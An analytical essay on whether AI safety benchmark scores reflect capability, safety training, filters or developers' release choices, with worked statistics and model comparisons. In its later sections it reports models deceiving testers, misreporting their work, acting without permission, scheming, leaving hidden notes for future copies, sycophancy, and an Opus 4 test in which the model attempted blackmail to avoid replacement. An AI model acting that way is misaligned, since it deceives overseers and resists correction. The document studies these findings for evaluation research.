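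MASK is a big improvement on TruthfulQA as a test of honesty, but ignorance can still raise a model's score. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and a model without a belief can't lie. If one model has a belief about every fact and lies half the time, it scores 50%. A weaker model that has no belief in 40% of the examples and lies in half of the rest lies in 30% of all examples, so it scores 70%. Yet both models lie half the time when they have a belief. The −0.60 correlation could therefore come partly from smaller models knowing less, though the published figure doesn't show how large that part is. Calculating the lie rate only over the examples where a model has a belief would remove this problem.

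### Producing a usable answer

Models can also gain or lose marks because the scorer can't interpret their answers. This matters most for small models, which often ramble or misunderstand the question. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran 26 open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters through five widely used benchmarks, including BBQ, where higher accuracy counts as less bias. A small model from the DeepSeek family often replied "Okay" or with other text instead of choosing A, B or C. Its accuracy came out near zero, so a reader of the leaderboard could mistake it for an extremely prejudiced model.

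On the open-ended benchmarks, a judge model gives each answer 0 if it is harmful, 1 if it is safe and 0.5 if it is neither clearly harmful nor a clear refusal. Gibberish and off-topic replies get 0.5. On AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts that its designers drew from government regulations and company policies, GPT-2 Small received this middle mark for 69% of its answers. Llama 3.2 3B received it for only 7%. GPT-2 Small is a model from 2019 without safety training, while Meta trained Llama 3.2 with human feedback. The final ranking depends on what one does with the unclear answers:

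| Treatment of unclear answers | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as half safe (the standard method) | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Count as safe | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Leave out | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Count as harmful | 0.24 | 0.50 |

GPT-2 Small scores as safer than Llama under three of the four rules for scoring unclear answers. It gave harmful answers to 7% of the prompts, compared with 43% for Llama, but this is probably because it can't write useful harmful answers, not because it refuses to. If a comparison includes many models like these two, the choice of rule could determine whether capability and safety correlate positively or negatively.

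Shaik and colleagues found more unclear answers when the text was less fluent, less coherent or less related to the prompt. They trained a program on features of the prompts, answers and models to predict which answers the judge would call unclear. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it reached a balanced accuracy of 83% for models it had never seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained to follow instructions gave fewer unclear answers (a correlation of −0.49). Larger models also tended to give fewer, but the correlation with the number of parameters was only −0.27 and could be chance.

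Results also depend on the choice of judge. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B judged the same HarmBench responses from 16 small models, they agreed on 75% of the responses and gave opposite verdicts on 4%. On the remaining 21%, one judge called the response unclear and the other gave a definite verdict.

Shaik and colleagues suggest reporting the share of unclear answers and multiplying the safety score by the share of clear ones. This lowers GPT-2 Small's score to 0.18 and Llama 3.2 3B's to 0.49. The share of unclear answers is worth reporting, but the multiplication overcorrects if one reads the result as a safety score. A model that produced only gibberish would get zero, the same as a model that helped with every harmful request. The multiplication would also make stronger models look safer because they write more clearly. Shaik and colleagues present the adjusted score as a diagnostic,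 not a finished measure of safety.

On AirBench, models with 7 billion or more parameters give far fewer unclear answers, so a panel of large chat models may largely escape the problem there. Tests of agents bring it back, because an agent has to produce output in a format that software can use. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B gave a valid answer to only 208 of 300 items on InjecAgent, the test of resistance to hidden instructions. The treatment of invalid answers, which already decided whether Llama 3.1 8B ranked above Gemini 2.5 Flash, can also separate two models that resisted nearly the same share of attacks in their valid answers:

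| Treatment of invalid answers | Qwen 2.5 7B (194 of 300 valid) | Amazon Nova Pro (275 of 300 valid) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| Count as safe | 74.0% | 63.7% |
| Count as successful attacks | 38.7% | 55.3% |

The less reliable model comes out 10 points ahead under one rule and 17 points behind under another. Leaving out invalid answers means comparing the models on different items, and the items on which a weak model gives invalid answers might be the hardest. The choice of rule didn't reverse any of Wang and colleagues' conclusions about the panel as a whole, but it changed the size of several correlations.

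### Being able to do the harm

Incompetence can also pass for safety, as it does on AgentHarm. In the audit, an agent's AgentHarm score is one minus the share of a task's grading criteria that the agent meets, averaged over 44 kinds of harmful task. Imagine a task with five criteria:

- An agent that refuses meets none of them and scores 1.
- An agent that tries to do the harm but uses the wrong tool after the first step meets one criterion and scores 0.8.
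- An agent that tries and succeeds scores 0.

The second and third agents are equally willing to do harm. If a developer improved only the second agent's tool use, its safety score would fall from 0.8 to 0. Capability would appear to make models less safe. This is correct in the sense that the improved agent is more dangerous, but its character would not have changed.

Measuring refusals separately helps distinguish safety from incompetence. AgentHarm's software records whether the agent refused but doesn't use that record to calculate the score. When Wang and colleagues replaced the score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini, the correlation with resistance to jailbreaks fell only from +0.72 to +0.67. So incompetence doesn't fully explain AgentHarm scores, at least among models that can operate tools at all.

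The same effect probably shows up in Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot. Across 27 base models, capability correlated at −0.66 with the share of plain harmful requests that failed and at −0.79 with the share of jailbreaks that failed. Base models rarely have any training in refusal, so these attacks mostly fail when the model can't follow the request or doesn't know the answer. More capable base models can follow more requests and know more answers, so fewer attacks on them fail.

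### Does a high correlation show that a test measures capability?

A correlation across existing models also reflects how companies built them. Stronger models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. The +0.82 correlation between ETHICS scores and capability could exist because the developers of strong models also taught them more about ethics. In that case, the test might be measuring safety work rather than general ability.

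This objection also works in reverse. Suppose that, among five models, the more capable ones know more about weapons, so the weakest is the safest on WMDP and rho is −1. The developers of the two strongest models then remove the dangerous knowledge, a technique called unlearning, which makes those two the safest. From the weakest model to the strongest, the safety ranks are now 3, 2, 1, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest, and rho is +0.6. The test hasn't changed, and without unlearning, more capable models would still know more about weapons. A researcher could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing a panel with many heavily treated models.

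*Safetywashing* acknowledges that its correlations depend on the chosen models and don't prove causation, but defends them as a practical first step toward identifying which safety problems will remain as models improve. It argues that if a score rises with every larger model anyway, safety researchers should spend their time on something else. It also recommends that developers remeasure the correlations whenever new training techniques come into use.

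This reply works if the scores rise because of capability, or because of a safety technique that every developer has adopted and will keep using. But if they rise because safety teams put fresh effort into each new model, moving those teams to other problems could stop the improvement, so the cause of the correlation matters for deciding where to spend research money.

Results for base models help to separate these explanations, because base models haven't had the safety training that developers add later.

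| Benchmark | 27 base models | 26 chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | +0.70 | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.70 | +0.81 |
| Sycophancy | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| WMDP | −0.91 | −0.89 |
| Plain harmful requests | −0.66 | −0.18 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.79 | −0.31 |

Scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and WMDP depend heavily on capability even in base models, so later safety training can't be the main reason. This is good evidence for Ren and colleagues' reading of the three benchmarks, which is also plausible because all three test knowledge. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers can filter a base model's training text, and newer base models may have had better text in other ways.

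The objection is stronger for harmful requests and jailbreaks. The correlation is much weaker among chat models than among base models, which suggests that post-training changes it a lot. Ren and colleagues take the low figures for chat models as a sign that jailbreak tests measure something distinct from capability. They may be right, but differences in refusal training among the chat models could also have hidden a strong dependence on capability. The correlation of −0.31 therefore describes one set of chat models from 2024 and earlier, and may not hold for the next.

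The negative correlation may not hold for newer models, since it was weakly positive for those in Wang and colleagues' audit. The audit is not a replication, because it used different jailbreak tests and two capability benchmarks instead of twelve. Wang and colleagues also ran their own principal component analysis on three safety scores and two capability scores from 18 models. The first component captured 48.7% of the variation, but a comparison with random data did not support a common factor, so they drew no conclusion from it.

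A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can change sign as models improve. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues note that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA, because they repeated misconceptions more often, but that the trend later reversed with still larger models.

A valid safety test would also correlate strongly with capability if capability made models safer. If stronger models cause fewer accidents because they understand instructions better, for example, a valid test of accidents would follow capability closely, and rejecting it for that reason would discard evidence of a real link. The correlation alone can't distinguish such a test from one that merely measures knowledge. The test's content can help tell them apart, as it does with the two halves of BBQ, and so can a design like MASK's, which measures knowledge and behaviour separately.

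A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good, either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. MoralChoice, another test that Ren and colleagues tried, had a moderate correlation of +0.47 among chat models, but most models scored around 100%, so the correlation is little help in telling which of them behave better.

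## Do developers put more safety work into their most capable models?

If developers put more safety work into their more capable models, safety scores will rise with capability even on tests that don't depend on general ability. The public record from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they often do, though some smaller models have scored safer than their developer's most capable current model. Some of the extra work goes into filters around the model rather than the model itself, so the same model can score quite differently with and without them.

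### Budgets and thresholds

More capable models can receive more safety work for two reasons. A developer with a large budget can pay for both capability and safety work, which makes safety work part of a confounding path. A developer can also add safeguards because its tests show that a new model is powerful, which makes safety work a mediator.

Both paths can produce a positive correlation between capability and safety. In this invented example, a model scores 90 on safety with extensive safety work and 70 with little. The threshold for extensive work is a capability of 6.

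| Model | Capability | Safety score if budget decides | Safety score if the threshold decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich developer, large model | 9 | 90 | 90 |
| Poor developer, large model | 7 | 70 | 90 |
| Rich developer, small model | 5 | 90 | 70 |
| Poor developer, small model | 3 | 70 | 70 |

Rho between capability and safety is 0.45 if budget determines how much safety work a model gets, and 0.89 if the capability threshold does. If the poor developer finds a cheap way to raise its small model's capability from 3 to 7, the model's safety score stays at 70 in the first case. In the second, it rises to 90, provided that the developer can afford the safeguards it has promised.

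### What the thresholds trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company built its safety policy on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded certain capability levels, such as being able to help create dangerous weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary protections, called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), if the model was far enough below every threshold. If a model passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and, at the same time, assess the model again to confirm that it didn't need stronger ones.

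The thresholds also change. In March 2025, Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states and split its threshold for automating AI research into two levels. Equally capable models from different years may therefore face different requirements.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its most capable model of September 2026 still compares the model with such thresholds. Anthropic released the model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It judges that the model has passed CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model hasn't reached CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Fable 5.1, the public version, therefore has the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable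 5.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar rules. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model that reaches the High level in a field such as biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which the company plans extra protection against theft and misuse. A small model below these levels still gets ordinary safety training and tests, but it doesn't trigger the extra safeguards.

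These duties mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A company that discovers its model is good at biology has to make it harder to misuse, but doesn't have to make it more honest. Thresholds should therefore strengthen capability's correlation with resistance to misuse more than its correlation with good conduct in general. Wang and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since capability correlated at +0.34 with resisting jailbreaks and at −0.16 with avoiding blackmail and leaking. This is weak support, because both estimates are imprecise and their jailbreak test covered many kinds of forbidden requests.

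### Unequal effort in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within days of each other in April 2025. It published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for o3, including results from outside testers, but not for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. In Anthropic's tests that summer, o3 behaved better than GPT-4.1, as one would expect if stronger models get more safety work. However, o3 was also trained to reason at length before answering, so the extra testing may not be why it behaved better.

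Developers don't always publish a full report on their flagship model, either. xAI launched Grok 4, its strongest model at the time, in July 2025 but didn't publish a model card until August.

Developers often publish less about the safety of open-weight models. In July 2026, the cloud company Ubicloud compared three such models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with the closed model Claude Opus 4.8. It described this as the first public safety study of the three open-weight models, whereas closed models come with detailed reports. The study is weak evidence about how safe the models are, partly because Opus 4.8 was the baseline and helped to run and write the study. Without earlier reports, outsiders can't tell how much safety work the developers did.

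Outside testing also varies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model. Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings so that it could try to reproduce them and compare them with its own investigations of the snapshots and final versions. Such testing can improve a model before release, so it is safety work as well as measurement. It remains the exception, though. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies still do much of the testing themselves.

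Governments can also push a developer to do more safety work on a powerful model. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that involved cybersecurity. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic restored access worldwide on July 1, with the weakness addressed. A weaker model with the same flaw might not have attracted this attention. A safety score from early June may be out of date for the version that returned in July.

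Companies put different amounts of safety work into their leading models. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four of these models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes an earlier comparison that averaged six tests of high-risk behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro led on capability but trailed on safety, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored safest. If capability alone determined how much safety work a model received, models this close in capability should differ less.

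### Smaller models that score safer

Anthropic released the small Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under ASL-2, while its larger models Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 had the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Yet Haiku 4.5 had a lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour than either larger model in Anthropic's automated alignment tests. The ASL-3 safeguards are meant to prevent weapons misuse and theft of the model, so they wouldn't necessarily improve a model's behaviour in these tests.

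Similarly, in September 2026, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, on Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse somewhat more readily and was quicker to believe users who claimed authorisation without proof. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. It also did better than the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5, so the audit doesn't favour small models in general.

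An outside ranking also puts a small Claude model ahead of a large one. Superagent's *Safety Benchmark for AI* averages scores for resisting malicious prompts, protecting data and getting facts right. Haiku 4.5 scored 81 out of 100, while Opus 4.1 scored 78. OpenAI's models show the opposite pattern. GPT-5 scored highest among them with 83, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 77. Superagent is a vendor running its own test, and only six points separate the top ten models, so small changes to the test could reorder them.

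A possible explanation is that safety work on one model carries over to the next. Once a team has built training examples that teach a flagship to refuse dangerous requests, it can reuse them on a small model with little extra work. The small model may also come out later and benefit from better methods. A developer could then put far more safety work into its flagship without making it score higher on safety than the small model.

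### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different system-level safeguards, which are filters or monitors that block requests or answers without changing the model. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and its safeguards stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in these fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

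A test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks could therefore give the two versions very different scores, even though their underlying capability is the same. The difference would show how well the filters work, but not how safety training affects behaviour, because both versions have had the same training. To measure the effect of safety training, an experiment would have to vary it and hold computing power fixed.

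The pair also provides unusually direct evidence that capability leads to safety work. Anthropic explains that it set the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 with a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyber tasks, so they sometimes block harmless requests. They trigger more often than the filters on Opus 5. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the audit of misaligned behaviour, but Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, has stricter cyber filters than Opus 5. The correlation between capability and safety across these models could therefore be negative if safety is measured without the filters and positive if it is measured with them.

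Anthropic states in each section of the system card which version it tested. It generally uses Mythos 5.1 to show what the underlying model can do, and Fable 5.1 to show what the public will experience. There is also a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, and some outside testers received versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. On Anthropic's website, the safety instructions given to the model before each conversation also improved its handling of harmful requests. One training run can therefore supply several points for a plot of capability against safety, and a researcher has to decide which one to use.

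Filters can lower the capability score as well. The earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model. Fable 5's safeguards passed risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, most evaluators reached the model through its API, the connection that lets software send requests to a model. Flagged prompts sent through the API were refused, and evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its capability index.

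Suppose the underlying model would solve 60% of all tasks and the fallback model 40%, and the filter flags 8% of tasks regardless of difficulty:

- Without the filter, the score is 60%.
- If flagged tasks go to the fallback model, the score is 58.4%.
- If flagged tasks count as failures, the score is 55.2%.

A fallback is harder to correct for when users can't see it, because an evaluator would mistake the safeguard's weaker answers for a lack of ability. Anthropic at first silently reduced the quality of Fable 5's answers to people who wanted help training frontier language models. After a backlash, it began telling these users that it was switching them to Opus 4.8, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports.

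### Refusals by the model and refusals by a filter

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 includes filters for some models but not for others. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless requests of the same type. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index gives more weight to refusals and covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns.

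Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developers use. It runs open-weight models on local computers without safety classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests or answers. It aims to simulate what a motivated attacker would face, which is sensible because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter. But as a result, the index compares some models with filters to others without them.

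A refusal by a filter often looks different from one by the model. When a filter stops a request before the model sees it, the API returns a refusal without an answer, as it did with Fable 5, whereas a model that refuses writes its own reply. Artificial Analysis distinguishes between the two, which matters because counting refusals by filters can reverse a ranking.

In the following invented example, the score weights refusals twice as heavily as harmless answers. The filter blocks 75% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones, regardless of what the model would have done.

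| Version tested | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model with filter | 90% | 91% | 90 |
| Open-weight model alone | 80% | 94% | 85 |
| Closed model alone | 60% | 95% | 72 |
| Open-weight model with the same filter | 95% | 90% | 93 |

The closed model wins if only it has a filter. The open-weight model wins if both have the filter or neither does.

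Simply counting each kind of refusal would also mislead. In the example, the filter blocks 75% of the harmful requests before they reach the closed model. The model then refuses 60% of the rest, which is 15% of the total. A reader might conclude that the model rarely refuses on its own, although without the filter it would have refused 60% of all the requests. Dividing its refusals by the number of requests that reached it gives the right figure here. In practice, the requests that get past a filter are probably harder to recognise as harmful, so this figure could be too low.

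Which ranking matters depends on the user. A customer who buys access to a closed model gets the filter too, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has to add a filter or rely on the model's training. Zico Kolter, co-founder of Gray Swan, says in iAfrica's report on the company's tracker that people who host such a model themselves want to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in".

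The index may also influence the work it measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft developed the list of risks the index uses. Nvidia, which also makes open-weight models, has built the same list into tools that include targeted training to reduce those risks. Developers who use the tools could make their models safer against the harms the index covers without making them safer against others.

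### Measuring safety work

No developer publishes how much it spends on safety for each model, and the figure would be hard to calculate because the same researchers, training examples and filters can serve many models. Researchers who want to account for safety work therefore have to use measurable proxies for it.

| Proxy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Length of the system card | Measures publication as much as work. Of the more than 200 pages on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 40 cover capabilities. |
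| Outside testing before release | Testers may ask for the strongest models first, and may receive an early snapshot instead of the final version. |
| Grades for a company's safety practices | Every model from the company gets the same grade. |
| Size of the safety team | Companies report it themselves, and it doesn't show who worked on which model. |
| Safeguard level, such as ASL-3 | The developer assigns it according to capability. |

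The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies with help from a panel of independent reviewers. The 2025 index also includes a survey of companies on outside testing and safety teams. These sources could help explain why one company's models score safer than another's, but not why Haiku 4.5 scored safer than Opus 4.1, because both came from Anthropic and would share one grade.

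Haiku 4.5 has weaker safeguards than Opus 4.1 but behaved better, so safeguard level would be a misleading measure of safety work for these two models. It also follows capability too closely to be useful as a separate measure. If every model above a capability threshold has strict safeguards and no model below it does, the data contain no weak models with strict safeguards and no strong models without them. Researchers would need both kinds to separate the effect of safeguards from the effect of capability.

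## How does choosing which models to release change the correlation?

Developers train and test many versions of a model before releasing one, so a sample of public models includes only the versions they chose to release. The effect on the correlation between capability and safety depends on the rule they use to choose. Some rules create a correlation between unrelated scores, while others weaken or hide a real one. The limited public evidence suggests that developers mostly set minimum standards on particular safety tests, which would tend to weaken a real correlation rather than create a false one.

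### Two release rules, opposite correlations

Suppose capability *C* and safety *S* are unrelated across a large pool of candidate models. Both scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a candidate with *S* = 1 is safer than about 84% of the pool.

One company releases a candidate if *C* + *S* is above 0, so a good result on one score can make up for a poor result on the other. A candidate with *C* = −1 is released only if its safety is above 1, while for a candidate with *C* = 1, safety only has to be above −1. The weak models that are released are therefore unusually safe. The correlation is −0.47 among released models, compared with zero in the pool of candidates. The release decision is a collider here, like survival in the restaurant example.

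Rotating the axes by 45 degrees shows where the number comes from. Define

$$U=\frac{C+S}{\sqrt2},\qquad V=\frac{C-S}{\sqrt2}$$

*U* and *V* are also independent bell curves with standard deviation 1. The company ships a candidate if *U* is above 0. Cutting a bell curve in half at its mean reduces its variance from 1 to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. The rule doesn't involve *V*, which keeps its variance of 1. Since *C* = (*U* + *V*)/√2 and *S* = (*U* − *V*)/√2, the released models have

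$$\text{Cov}(C,S)=\frac{\text{Var}(U)-\text{Var}(V)}{2}=-\frac1\pi,\qquad \text{Var}(C)=\text{Var}(S)=\frac{\text{Var}(U)+\text{Var}(V)}{2}=1-\frac1\pi$$

and the correlation is

$$\frac{-1/\pi}{1-1/\pi}=-\frac{1}{\pi-1}\approx-0.47$$

The ordinary correlation here rounds to −0.47, and so does Spearman's rho, which is −7/15. A company that released every model whose percentile ranks on the two scores added up to more than 100 would get the same rho whether or not the scores followed bell curves.

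Another company requires more safety from more capable models, and ships a candidate only if *S* is greater than *C*. *V* must then be negative, so it has the smaller variance, and the same calculation gives a correlation of +0.47. A candidate with *C* = 1 has about a 16% chance of shipping under this rule, compared with 84% for a candidate with *C* = −1. The few highly capable models that ship are very safe. Both companies chose from the same pool without changing any models, so the difference in correlation comes from their release rules.

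### How selection hides a real link

A company that selects on safety alone can't create a correlation between unrelated scores, but it can weaken a real one. Suppose the correlation in the pool is 0.5, and the company ships only models of above-average safety. Capability can then be written as *C* = 0.5*S* + *E*, where *E* covers everything unrelated to safety and has a variance of 0.75. The release rule reduces the variance of *S* to 0.36 and leaves *E* alone, so the correlation among released models is

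$$\frac{0.5\sqrt{0.363}}{\sqrt{0.25\times0.363+0.75}}\approx0.33$$

Statisticians call this range restriction. The released models differ less in safety than the candidates did, so a larger share of their differences in capability is unrelated to safety. A stricter company that released only the safest tenth of its candidates would see a correlation of 0.23.

The same methods give the correlation among released models for other rules and other pools:

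| Release rule | Pool correlation −0.5 | Pool correlation 0 | Pool correlation +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off: *C* + *S* above 0 | −0.78 | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Rising bar: *S* above *C* | −0.04 | +0.47 | +0.78 |
| Fixed bar: *S* above 0 | −0.33 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Two fixed bars: *C* and *S* both above 0 | −0.14 | 0 | +0.27 |

The trade-off rule almost completely hides a real correlation of +0.5, and the rising bar almost completely hides one of −0.5. Fixed bars only shrink the correlation. Selection creates a correlation between unrelated scores when the amount of safety a model needs depends on how capable it is, which isn't the case with fixed bars.

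Developers may also compare each new model with the last one they released. Suppose a developer trains six generations, each more capable than the one before, with safety scores of 60, 50, 70, 40, 80 and 55. Rho across all six is 0.09. If the developer releases the first model and then only those safer than its last release, the public sees the generations that scored 60, 70 and 80, and rho is 1.

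### Models that developers held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but cancelled the launch in late September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in alignment tests, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't name publicly.

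However, GPT-6.1 Astra was also more capable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is done. These strengths may be connected to its failures, because an agent that works harder to get past obstacles may also be more likely to exceed its permissions. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off".

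OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work. Gray Swan lists it with 16 safety results, including the very low rate of cheating on tasks. Comparisons of public models can therefore include this more capable model, which behaves well on the cheating test, but not the scrapped model, which was also more capable but did worse on OpenAI's own test.

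According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the AI commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. So OpenAI doesn't require every new model to match the last one on every test.

An outside tester can also advise against a release. In 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. The model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that Apollo recommended against releasing that version, even inside the company.

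Anthropic released a later version of Opus 4 and published Apollo's findings in its system card. If it had released the early version, public panels would contain a highly capable model that did very badly on tests of scheming. But releasing the later version didn't remove every kind of bad behaviour. In a test described in the same system card, Opus 4 read fictional emails suggesting that an engineer was having an affair, and it tried multiple times to blackmail him to avoid being replaced.

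Apollo Research found that more capable models scheme more on average, though the results vary greatly between tasks and models. If this also holds for unreleased candidates, and developers hold back the ones that scheme most, comparing only public models will make the trend look weaker than it is.

### When selection fails

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

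OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. The tests of maths, coding and chat generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the experts' doubts were the only reason to hold back the update. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

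In early 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, so selection probably affected scores for resisting misuse more than scores for honesty. After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision fits that commitment. A panel that includes OpenAI models from both years therefore mixes models released under different rules.

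The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI then relied on users' reactions to decide whether to launch. If people like flattery, both steps favour a more sycophantic model. This resembles the trade-off rule, with popularity in place of capability.

The withdrawal also shows that one model name can cover several versions. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. A researcher who tested ChatGPT during those few days in April could have recorded a very different sycophancy score from one who tested it a week later, though both would have labelled the result "GPT-4o".

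Developers also delay releases without cancelling them. According to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, a Russian news report, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman postponed the company's open-weight model indefinitely in July 2025 to allow more safety checks. He explained that OpenAI couldn't take the model back once it was out. By contrast, OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update within about a day, so it makes sense for a company to apply a stricter release rule to open-weight models. If developers generally do this, selection will affect the open and closed models in a panel differently.

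### Choosing one version out of many

Besides rejecting models, a developer may have several acceptable versions and release the best. Suppose many companies each draw ten candidates from a pool in which capability and safety are unrelated, and each releases the candidate with the highest *C* + *S*. The correlation among the releases will be −0.49, about the same as under the trade-off rule. With two candidates per company, it will be −0.19. Choosing by capability alone doesn't create a correlation this way, because the chosen model's safety is still random.

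The best-documented case of developers choosing among versions concerns capability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site let developers test private versions and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten private models on the site between January and March 2025.

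Choosing the highest score inflates the result even when all the versions are identical, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of another model that had done about equally well in internal tests, and these scored 1059 and 1097.

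LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them is statistical noise. It adds that any developer may submit as many private versions as the site has capacity for. LMArena is right about the noise, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from it. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average.

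Versions of a model differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them can come from picking a better model. The total gain is uncertain. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in another it gives about 50 points from testing twenty. Several of its contributors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, although they disclose this and describe their own submissions.

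A researcher who uses Arena scores to measure capability would overestimate the models of developers that test the most versions. If these developers also do more safety work, the inflated scores would strengthen a positive correlation between capability and safety. The two scores might also come from different versions of a model, since Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the leaderboard version matches the public one.

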